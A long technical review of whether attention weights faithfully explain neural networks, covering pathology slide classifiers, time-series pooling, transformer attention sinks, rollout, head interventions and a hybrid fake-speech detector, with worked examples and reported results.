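Additive pooling can't represent evidence that counts only in combination, such as two kinds of tissue that together indicate a mutation. Hense and colleagues expect it to be less accurate on tasks that depend on such interactions, although Javed and colleagues found no example of this. Any map with one number per patch has a similar limitation. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a network's behaviour with readable decision rules that combine evidence from different regions.

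### Removing patches from the slide

Intervention tests provide more direct evidence. Hense and colleagues removed patches in the order given by different heatmaps and measured the effect on the prediction. They used four collections of slides and networks with either attention pooling or the TransMIL design. Their own heatmap uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they supplied:

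$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the later layer, and $q_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ supplied to it.

The result is familiar for the simplest attention network, assuming that the last layer multiplies the pooled features $z$ by the parameters $u$ without adding a constant and that the attention weights stay fixed.

1. The pooled feature $z_m$ receives the relevance $u_m z_m$, its share of the output.
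2. Patch $k$ supplied $a_k h_{km}$ of $z_m$, so it receives the fraction $a_k h_{km}/z_m$ of that relevance, which is $a_k u_m h_{km}$.
3. Adding this up over all features gives $a_k\,(u \cdot h_k) = a_k s_k$.

Relevance propagation therefore gives the contribution that an attention heatmap leaves incomplete. Any advantage over attention in such a network comes from including $s_k$.

Hense and colleagues report that their heatmap outperformed the earlier methods on every task and with both designs. The advantage was largest for TransMIL on biomarkers, molecular properties of a tumour that pathologists often can't see reliably. Attention should work worst here, because TransMIL mixes information between patches and one slide may contain evidence both for and against a biomarker. They conclude that widely used explanation methods "regularly yield misleading results".

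The three-patch example shows how a removal test can expose a misleading attention heatmap. Removing the brightest patch raises the probability of cancer to 0.98, and the probability falls only when the tumour patch is removed next. If the weights ranked the patches by their support for cancer, the first removal would have lowered the probability. According to *GCE-MIL* (2026), ordinary training optimises attention weights only for accuracy, and people then reuse them as evidence. The weights might become a better guide if training also rewarded their quality as evidence.

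Removing the highlighted patches shows whether the network needed them, but not whether they would have been enough by themselves. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that the most-attended patches may be redundant or insufficient for the correct prediction. It therefore measures how quickly confidence rises as patches are added and how few are needed for the diagnosis. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that are already trained, because attention scores don't show whether a small set of patches can reproduce the output.

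The alternatives to attention also have weaknesses. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) tested gradient heatmaps on CLAM, a common attention-based slide classifier, and measured how well each heatmap identified the regions that matter to the decision. On slides of lung adenocarcinoma, plain gradients scored 0.165, a random map scored 0.147, and the paper's new method scored 0.312. Plain gradients did better on the other lung cancer subtype, scoring 0.396 against 0.200 for the random map, but the results varied widely. Without a better gradient method, Bastings and Filippova's advice to use gradients instead of attention may therefore not help much on slides.

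Some results favour attention over gradient heatmaps. *HexMIL* (2026) describes a network that detects CT scans altered by AI. The brightest point of its attention map fell inside the altered region in 92.6% of cases, compared with 82.6% for Grad-CAM and 91.5% for a later version of Grad-CAM. When self-attention mixed the patches before pooling, classification was nearly as good, but the map no longer corresponded to locations in the scan. Attention can locate relevant regions well when each weight belongs to a single patch.

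However, a heatmap method that is much better at locating tumours may be only slightly better at identifying the patches that affect the output. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compares heatmap methods other than attention on Camelyon16. In ranking tumour patches above healthy ones, its own method scored 0.949 and occlusion scored 0.625, where 0.5 is chance. In a test that removed patches in order of importance, the two methods' scores differed by only 0.033, though the difference was statistically reliable.

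### Heatmaps that exaggerate small differences

The way researchers draw attention heatmaps can hide the fact that the weights barely affect the prediction. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a common procedure that rescales each slide's weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On a slide with 10,000 patches, equal weights would all be 0.0001. If the learned weights range from 0.00009 to 0.00011, the rescaled heatmap still runs from the darkest colour to the brightest. Replacing these weights with equal ones might hardly change the prediction, but the heatmap would not show this.

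A network sometimes gives nearly equal attention weights to all the patches on a slide. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) shows heatmaps from two networks on the same colour scale, and those from a gated version of Ilse and colleagues' attention often look close to uniform. Such a network may still be accurate, because a patch's contribution also depends on its features.

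Pathologists can't detect this problem by reviewing the heatmaps, because rescaling makes a faint preference for tumour tissue look convincing. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* relies on such a review and presents its heatmaps only as qualitative evidence. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, write that the validity of heatmaps in this field "has barely been investigated" and propose a general framework for evaluating them.

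### Features or local predictions: the test on time series

Early and colleagues made the closest comparison between weighting features and weighting local predictions, in experiments on time series. They trained networks on 85 datasets with three kinds of convolutional layers (FCN, ResNet and InceptionTime). They tested attention, additive and conjunctive pooling, as well as instance pooling, which averages the local predictions without learned weights.

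The heatmaps were tested by removing the highest-ranked time points in blocks of 5% until half were gone. The result is the average fall in the class score minus the fall when time points were removed in random order. A result of zero means the heatmap's ranking was no better than chance.

| Pooling | Heatmap | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | weights | −0.02 | 0.62 | −0.91 | −0.10 |
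| Instance | local predictions | 6.87 | 6.34 | 4.26 | 5.82 |
| Additive | weights and local predictions | 6.44 | 6.53 | 4.96 | 5.98 |
| Conjunctive | weights and local predictions | 6.36 | 6.44 | 4.55 | 5.78 |

Attention weights did no better than a random order, while the other three heatmaps did about equally well. It would be natural to conclude that weights become informative when they multiply local predictions. But in these networks $g$ is a single linear layer, $g(h) = Wh + b$, and the three designs with attention then become almost the same network:

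$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{attention:}\quad & W\Big(\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j h_j\Big) + b\\
\text{additive:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_j \left(W a_j h_j + b\right) = W\Big(\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j h_j\Big) + b\\
\text{conjunctive:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j\left(W h_j + b\right) = W\Big(\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_j a_j h_j\Big) + \bar a\, b
\end{aligned}
$$

Attention and additive pooling compute the same function. Conjunctive pooling only multiplies the constant $b$ by the average weight $\bar a$. The gap of about six points must therefore come mainly from what the heatmaps display. With a linear last layer, applying $W$ to each $a_j h_j$ easily recovers a local prediction after pooling. *SEA-Net* (2026), however, argues that none remains, and therefore recommends classifying each time point before pooling.

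The result with FCN layers doesn't fit this account. Average accuracy was 78.1% for attention pooling and 83.5% for additive pooling, although the formulas are identical. Attention's average rank across the datasets was much less affected, so a few failed training runs may be responsible, or the code may differ from the formulas. With ResNet and InceptionTime, the two designs' accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points, and the gap between their heatmaps was just as clear.

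The removal test also puts attention at a disadvantage because it measures the score of one class, while attention weights apply to all classes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, handles this by averaging the class-specific maps over all classes before comparing them with attention. Early and colleagues attribute attention's poor result to its lack of class information.

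Attention did better on a test that measured only how well it located the signal. Early and colleagues generated artificial web traffic data and planted a distinctive pattern in most of the recordings. On a measure that rewards ranking the planted points first, attention with InceptionTime scored 0.42 and conjunctive pooling 0.69. A random order would score at most 0.29 on average, since no pattern covers more than 288 of the 1,008 time points. In the removal test on the same data, attention scored −1.60, worse than chance. The attention weights ranked some of the planted points highly but did not indicate how those points affected the class score.

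These results weaken the argument about surplus parameters. The attention module in all three designs adds only about 1,000 parameters, or at most 0.4% of the network, and the number is the same whether the heatmap succeeds or fails. A network with a separate module can also produce a heatmap that passes a removal test. The lower removal scores that Early and colleagues report for more complex networks are weak evidence of a trade-off between complexity and faithfulness. InceptionTime, which they call the most complex, has fewer parameters than ResNet, at 422,000 against 505,000 on one dataset. The removal scores also depend on the size of each network's raw outputs, so comparing them across networks is unreliable.

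The results are weaker evidence about whether shared parameters would make the weights themselves more informative. None of the designs computes its weights as an extra output of $g$, as FC4 would, and Early and colleagues don't report a removal test for the conjunctive weights alone. Those weights would probably do about as badly as ordinary attention weights, since the two networks are nearly identical. Instance pooling, which has no learned weights, scored as well as conjunctive pooling, so most of the useful information in the conjunctive heatmap probably comes from the local predictions.

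This matters for FC4 because its confidence map, like an attention heatmap, shows the weights but not the predictions they multiply. Because FC4's predictions all have the same length, a low-confidence patch cannot contribute more than a high-confidence one, as the tumour patch did in the example. But the map still doesn't show the direction in which each patch shifts the answer. A fuller heatmap would show the confidence together with the local colour estimate, as the successful maps for time series combine the weight with the local class score.

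## Attention in transformers

Most of the networks above weight their inputs once, shortly before the prediction. A transformer does this in every layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A single transformer can therefore have idle weights, misranked inputs and mixed features, and researchers have measured all three.

### From one attention layer to many

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and represents each one by a list of numbers. From this list, an attention head computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the weight that the first token gives the second. The value is the information that the second token then passes on. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these lists for all the tokens, the head computes

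$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. An attention heatmap shows $A$, or one row of it, but not $V$.

The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single text produces 144 different heatmaps. A layer adds the outputs of its heads to what each token already had:

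$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, f^h(x_j)$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is an entry of $A$ for head $h$, and $f^h(x_j)$ is the value of token $j$ after a final set of parameters has transformed it. The first term, $x_i$, is the residual path, which carries the token's own vector past the layer unchanged. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately and adds its output to its input. Attention heatmaps show neither the residual path nor the feed-forward block.

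From the second layer onwards, the heads work on tokens that already contain information from other tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measured this mixing in BERT by using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each position. In examples averaging 58 tokens, the median share from the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. For 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had the largest share.

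A bright spot in a late layer therefore marks a mixture of tokens. It may still point to roughly the right place, because most of the added information came from nearby tokens. Brunner and colleagues could also use a simple linear transformation to recover the original token from 93% of the lists in the last layer.

### Large weights on short values

Each token adds $\alpha f(x)$ to the output of a head, so a large weight $\alpha$ on a value $f(x)$ close to zero adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures a token's contribution by the length of $\alpha f(x)$ instead of by the weight alone.

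This explained why many heads in BERT can give very large weights to the separator, a marker token between two passages, although Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that changing these weights did not affect the model's predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia and compared the weight of each token with the length of $f(x)$. The two were negatively correlated, so they tend to cancel out.

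| Type of token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Marker at the start | −0.34 |
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The cancellation mainly affects markers and punctuation. For ordinary words, attention weight was almost unrelated to the length of the transformed value. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, so an ordinary word with twice the weight of another usually contributes more. But heads differ, and in the most variable head the longest transformed value was 13 times the length of the shortest.

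BERT also reduces the influence of common words through their values rather than their weights. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed value vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights had almost no relation to rarity.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the new measure on a German-to-English translation network. They matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight, or the largest contribution, and compared the pairs with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. The gain is modest given that the error rate with weights had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between training runs. Agreement with human annotators is also evidence only of plausibility.

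The length of $\alpha f(x)$ doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the probability of the answer, and two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions. In the slide networks, the last layer's score showed whether a contribution raised or lowered the output, but no single score does this in a transformer because many later layers lie between a head and the answer.

### Different weights with the same output

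In a long text, many different sets of attention weights can give a head exactly the same output. For example, if each value is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produce an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2 |

The later layers receive only the sum, so switching between these heatmaps doesn't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues prove that, in general, if each value has $d_v$ numbers and the text has $n$ tokens, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent directions without changing the output. Requiring the weights to add up to one removes one direction. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so with 512 tokens at least 447 directions remain. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights and allowed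 a small change in the prediction, but these changes require no search and leave the output exactly the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, however, because the head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head must be able to compute any alternative weights this way. This rules out many attention matrices for long texts, because the scores are dot products of short query and key vectors.

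Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with the short values that Kobayashi and colleagues found there. But effective attention does not measure how much each token contributes to the output. In the example, it is about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for all three sets of weights, so it is highest for the third token even when the weights are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 and the second token supplies 1.8 of the total of 2. Effective attention can also be negative and need not add up to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a corrected version that avoids both problems.

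### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention weight regardless of its meaning. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that means only "start of text". In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted how many attention heads in three versions of Llama 3.1 gave this marker an average weight above 0.8.

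| Model | Heads | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70 billion parameters | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405 billion parameters | 16,128 | 78% |

Sinks form partly because the attention weights must add up to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the sink as a reservoir for weight that a head must assign even when no token is relevant. The first token suits this role because its value vector is short. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), its key vector is also short but gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

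Barbero and colleagues show how this works in one head of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it a high weight, and the apostrophe has the longest value vector. Otherwise, the head gives its weight to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector, so the head changes almost nothing. The bright first column in the heatmap means that the head is inactive.

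Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because repeated mixing would otherwise make all the tokens alike. They replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the change through Gemma's layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also found that small models they trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many, which is consistent with their argument.

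If attention sinks are a way to switch heads off, a model with a dedicated mechanism for doing so should not need them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Weight on the first token | Perplexity (lower is better) |
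|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gate on the values instead | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row could never close, and it left the sink almost intact although it added as many parameters as the gate in the second row. Extra parameters alone do not explain the better perplexity either, because using the same number for additional query heads only reduced it to 5.953.

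Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give another account in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. It has three steps and starts with extreme numbers inside the network.

1. An early feed-forward block adds huge numbers to a few channels of the first token.
2. Before each later attention block, the network divides every token's list by its length. The huge channels then dominate, and the token looks nearly the same in every text.
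3. The heads can learn a key for this constant token that attracts their spare weight.

In Llama 2 7B, the block that produces the extreme activations is in the second layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the attention weight on the first token jumps at about the same layer. But an attention sink, the heavy weight on that token, can form without extreme activations. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, gating the values reduced the average peak activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention weight. Sun and colleagues also suppressed the extreme activations while preserving the sinks.

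Whether a model needs its sink depends on how it was trained. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the start marker always first and then left the marker out, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The gated models learned without a sink and did slightly better than the ordinary one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. Sun and colleagues, however, found that suppressing sinks did not have to harm language modelling.

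Vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens, have similar artefacts. Qiu and colleagues cite Darcet and colleagues (2023), who found that some redundant patches act as "registers" that store attention. A bright patch in an attention heatmap may therefore mark a storage place rather than an object the network recognised.

Leaving the sink out of a heatmap can also mislead, because rescaling the remaining weights can make a head that was nearly switched off appear to have a strong preference. If a head gives 0.95 to the start marker, 0.04 to one word and 0.01 to another, the two words' rescaled weights are 0.8 and 0.2 without the marker. The rescaled heatmaps of tissue slides exaggerate small differences in the same way.

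### A bracket language with many solutions

Trained models tend to develop attention sinks. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead ask what a task itself requires of the attention weights. Their task is to continue sequences of balanced brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

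A programmer would solve this by keeping a list of the open brackets and looking up the latest one. A transformer could do the same by putting all its attention weight on the last unmatched bracket, which would make its heatmap easy to read. But equal weights also work if the values of matching brackets cancel. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are the lists of numbers representing the two kinds of bracket.

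| Token | Value | Readable weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | $a$ | 1 | 1/3 |
| [ | $b$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| ] | $-b$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| Weighted sum | | $a$ | $a/3$ |

Both sums point in the direction of $a$, and the normalisation that follows removes the difference in length, so the later layers can detect the open bracket from either. When the weights are equal, the heatmap shows nothing about the task, because all the information about the bracket comes from the values.

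The theorem covers transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under some further technical conditions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if its second layer satisfies

$$(k_{\text{open}} - k_{\text{close}})\cdot(q - q') = 0$$

for the keys of every matching pair and the queries $q$ and $q'$ of any two closing brackets. This means that the ratio between the weights of an opening bracket and its partner is the same for both queries. The values can then offset that ratio, so that the pair always cancels. Wen and colleagues also construct networks for which the condition is sufficient. Many patterns satisfy it, including equal weights, so the attention patterns are not completely arbitrary, but they need not resemble the structure of the task.

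The first half of the proof uses the fact that inserting a matched pair such as "()" into a sequence never changes which bracket can come next. A network that is right at every length must therefore give the same answer however many pairs are inserted, which is possible only if each pair adds nothing to the sum.

In the experiments, networks with at least 97% accuracy typically did not learn the readable pattern, and their heatmaps differed widely. Adding a loss term that favoured balance helped the networks with longer sequences.

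The theorem shows that a model's accurate predictions are no evidence that its attention heatmap is readable. It doesn't establish how often language models compute in the value vectors, which the heatmap doesn't display, and the bracket language is far simpler than English. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that inspect one component alone, and say that this criticism does not contradict attempts to reconstruct a network's whole computation.

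### Multiplying weights across layers

Attention rollout, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), tries to account for the mixing of information across tokens by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Before multiplying, the usual form averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual path. The product traces the weights in the last layer back to the input tokens, which a heatmap of one layer cannot do.

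But rollout uses the attention weights without the values. For example, a text could have three tokens (a start marker, "not" and "good") and pass through two layers with the same attention weights.

| Token | Weight on the marker | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "good" | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For the last token, rollout assigns 64% to the marker, 8% to "not" and 28% to "good". If the marker's values are zero, it passes on no information and only reduces the weight on the other tokens. Rollout compounds the error from each layer's sink across the network. Multiplying the contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measure would avoid this error but still leave out the feed-forward blocks.

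A theorem by Barbero and colleagues helps explain what products of attention weights measure. For every path from an input token to a later position, it multiplies the weights along the path. The sum of these products, times a constant, is an upper limit on how strongly a small change in the token can affect that position. The true effect can be much smaller, and the theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed when the token changes.

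### Removing and altering heads

Interventions on whole heads provide better evidence. In the simplest kind, ablation, an experimenter sets one head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews these experiments and concludes that attention gives a partial but valuable signal when researchers test it this way.

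Induction heads show how an attention heatmap can supply a hypothesis that an intervention then tests. When a phrase begins to repeat, these heads find its earlier occurrence and help predict what comes next. If a text mentions "Anna Kovacs" and later "Anna", the heatmap of such a head would show a high weight on "Kovacs", which suggests what the head does. Olsson and colleagues (2022) removed such heads and found that the model became worse at learning from examples in its prompt but kept other abilities.

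Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by rescaling its attention heads. The review describes work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who identified heads associated with particular subjects. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34 to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. When they reversed the contribution of heads associated with colour, a model that describes pictures left colours out of its descriptions. This is strong evidence that some heads have fairly specific functions, but weaker evidence that attention heatmaps explain a model's decisions, because Basile and colleagues identified the heads by the words their outputs favour, not by their attention weights.

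Ablating a head removes its attention weights and values together, so a large effect doesn't show that the heatmap describes the head correctly. A small effect is also ambiguous, because heads can be redundant and some compensate only after others are removed. A head may also have different functions in different contexts. Setting a head's output to zero can put the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use.

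Patching is a more precise intervention. An experimenter runs the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as a name, and copies one head's output from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to the name in the first text, the head carries information about the name. To test the heatmap, the experimenter can copy only the attention weights and leave the values unchanged. If the answer then changes, the choice of tokens mattered, not just the information at those tokens.

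These interventions don't explain why a head gives a token its weight. Researchers at Anthropic addressed this question in 2025 by splitting each token's list of numbers into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. The score between two tokens is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. The largest terms show which pairs produced the weight. This explains the heatmap, but the weight's effect on the answer still needs a separate test.

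### Moving attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to shift attention toward function tokens in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant of at most 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads. They report that this raised attention on these tokens by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. The larger Llama model got worse, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

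Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it, and that function tokens matter because of what the network computes at their positions. These conclusions fit the evidence from attention sinks and value vectors, but their own experiment supports them only weakly. They checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although their argument depends most on the lack of benefit at 40 to 90 tokens.

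The size of the change is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the unchanged tokens by about 7.4, so a rise of only 16 to 24% would require the function tokens to have held about four fifths of the attention already. The starting values match the paper's averages over all tokens at that distance, so the figures may not isolate function tokens. It is also unclear whether the test measured behaviour, because the paper reports the effects in percentage points of "degradation", which it calculates from attention weights, not predictions.

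Their second argument comes from a test in which the models had to pick the right name from four. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. Attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in Llama, so the model that kept more attention at long range also picked the right name more often. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless say that the success rates run against what attention would predict. Within each of these two models, success did rise with distance while attention fell, but the facts were also further apart in those trials, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

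A clearer version of the experiment would measure both the probability of the correct word and the attention on the altered tokens at the same distances. It would also need a control that moves the same amount of attention to random tokens.

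## One attention mechanism that passes on one task and fails on another

In most of the evidence so far, the attention weights that passed a test and those that failed it came from different networks, so design differences could explain the results. A July 2026 study tested a single trained fake-speech detector in two settings. The detector's attention weights agreed with the effects of removal in one setting but not in the other.

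### Two kinds of fake speech

Systems that recognise people by their voice face two kinds of attack. In physical access, the attacker plays a recording of the real speaker to the microphone. In logical access, the attacker submits speech that software has synthesised or converted from another voice. A replayed recording carries traces of the loudspeaker, the microphone and the room, while synthetic speech carries small irregularities left by the software.

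Most fake-speech detectors now build on a large network trained on unlabelled speech. *Two Views, One Truth* (2025) describes these networks as a substantial improvement on handcrafted features (measurements that engineers choose in advance), but notes that the networks still generalise poorly. Hybrid detectors that use both have worked well.

The detector in the July study is a hybrid of this kind. Its speech network is WavLM-Large, which learned to predict masked stretches of speech. Its 152 handcrafted measurements include irregularities in pitch and loudness and the energy in different frequency bands. Cross-attention combines the two, taking its queries from the handcrafted measurements and its keys and values from WavLM.

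```
recording → 152 handcrafted measurements → 6 queries
recording → WavLM → 13 of its layers → keys and values
queries and keys → 6 × 13 attention weights (the heatmap)
weights × values → combined features → classifier → genuine or fake
```

The heatmap therefore shows which WavLM layers each group of handcrafted cues draws on. The weights are highest on layers 6 to 8.

### Removing the cues and the layers

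The researcher ran two tests on the finished detector. The first test zeroed the whole handcrafted branch. The second removed the WavLM layers from the attention path one at a time and compared the resulting rise in error with the attention each layer had received. The error measure is the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

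| | Replayed speech | Synthetic or converted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full detector | 2.00% | 2.19% |
| Error without the handcrafted branch | 2.76% | 1.52% |
| Change in percentage points (95% interval) | +0.76 (0.53 to 1.07) | −0.67 (−0.83 to −0.39) |
| Rank correlation between a layer's attention and the effect of removing it | +0.62 (p = 0.03) | −0.28 (p = 0.35) |

The cues help the detector catch replays, probably because WavLM learned to represent what a person says regardless of the microphone and so discards many of the traces that reveal a replay. The detector does better on synthetic speech without the cues.

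A branch can receive attention and still make the detector worse, because the weights only determine how the detector mixes WavLM's layers. In standard attention, each query's weights over the 13 layers sum to one, so each row of the heatmap has the same total whether the cues help, harm or do nothing. The classifier that follows determines how the mixture affects the decision.

Suppose that positive scores mean "genuine", and that WavLM alone gives a clear genuine recording a score of 4 and a difficult one 0.4. If the branch adds an uninformative −0.6 to both, the clear recording still passes with 3.4, but the difficult one fails with −0.2. Such noise sometimes corrects a mistake, but because WavLM is right far more often than wrong, the noise causes more mistakes than it corrects. The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. Removing the branch lowered the error most on the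 two hardest of the 13 synthesis and conversion methods, from 8.95% to 6.30% and from 3.20% to 2.10%. The error hardly changed on most of the attacks that the detector already handled well.

Comparing separately trained detectors would not have revealed these opposite effects. On a separate development set, the error was 1.40% for a detector trained without the handcrafted cues and 1.58% for the full design, which is not a reliable difference.

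### What 13 layers can show

Each correlation is based on 13 data points, one per layer. A rank correlation of 0.62 typically means that attention and removal rank about 70% of the pairs of layers in the same order. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for replay and from about −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. The synthetic speech result (p = 0.35) is therefore evidence against a strong positive relation, but it is compatible with a weak one, none, or a negative one, so it doesn't show that the weights are unfaithful.

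The positive result is also fragile. A common correction for running two tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which a p-value of 0.03 would not meet. The difference between the two correlations has similarly modest support. Its p-value is about 0.03 if the correlations are independent, but they may not be, since both come from the same detector.

The test may also have missed a real relation for synthetic speech. Each WavLM layer builds on the one before, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and can replace a missing one. The researcher acknowledges this problem and proposes removing neighbouring layers together. The method of removal adds another uncertainty, because it sets a layer's key and value to zero, and a key of zero gives a score of zero but still a positive weight after the softmax. Unless the detector also excludes the layer from the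 softmax, the layer takes a share of the attention and contributes nothing, which weakens the whole mixture.

The correlations cover only the layers, not the cues. The researcher removed all the handcrafted cues together and never removed one of the six queries by itself, so the test cannot show whether the heatmap correctly matches a particular cue with a particular layer. The researcher concludes that attention can be trusted only where the branch contributes. This is plausible, but it generalises from two settings.

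The heatmap looked equally reliable in both tasks. When the researcher recalculated the average map from 200 random resamples of the recordings, the maps had an average rank correlation of 0.993, and the brightest cell never changed. This shows only that the researcher estimated the average precisely. The average weight in a cell varied by about 1.4% between resamples. If the average covers 4,000 recordings, the weights in single recordings must vary by about 0.014 × √4,000, or nearly 90% of their average. The maps for individual recordings could therefore differ greatly even though the average map is stable. The researcher also didn't retrain the detector to see whether the average itself would change.

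Both tests used recordings from 2019 that resemble the training data. On replayed speech from 2021, recorded in real rooms with other microphones, the detector's error was 40%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation for replay may not hold on the 2021 recordings.

### Weights that ignore the measured values

*CVTA* (2026) changed the attention weights of its patient forecaster, as Serrano and Smith had done in text classifiers. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the input to image classifiers.

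| Network | What the experimenters changed | What stayed the same | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detector | one WavLM layer's keys and values | the recording | error rate |
| Patient forecaster | attention weights | the patient's measurements | squared error |
| Image classifiers | pixels | the network's parameters | confidence in a class |

The forecaster predicts a patient's next measurement from the latest value of each variable, the time since it was taken and its recent slope. Two attention branches, one for the values and one for the slopes, calculate corrections that the network adds to the last value of the variable it is predicting:

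$$\hat y = x_{\text{last}} + \hat y_{\text{values}} + \hat y_{\text{slopes}}$$

In the masking test, the experimenters removed the three largest weights from each branch and, separately, the three smallest. Masking the largest weights raised the network's squared error on this dataset by 0.0417, to roughly 19 times its value of about 0.0023 without masking. The effect varied widely between variables. For oxygen saturation, the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, but for the liver enzyme ALT only from 0.0025 to 0.0036.

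The outcome for the largest weights was open. If all the variables had supplied similar features, the weights would have been idle and masking them would have changed almost nothing. But the small effect of the three smallest weights was nearly guaranteed. Let $s$ be the total weight removed, $\bar v_S$ the weighted average of the removed features and $\bar v_R$ that of the remaining ones. Masking and rescaling then change the branch's weighted sum by

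$$s\,(\bar v_R - \bar v_S)$$

The dataset has 37 variables, so the three smallest weights can total at most 3/37, or about 8%, and they usually total far less. In one prediction of lactate that the paper examines, the three largest held 50%. The smallest weights could have had the larger effect only if their variables had extreme features. A more demanding test would remove equal amounts of weight from the top and the bottom of the ranking.

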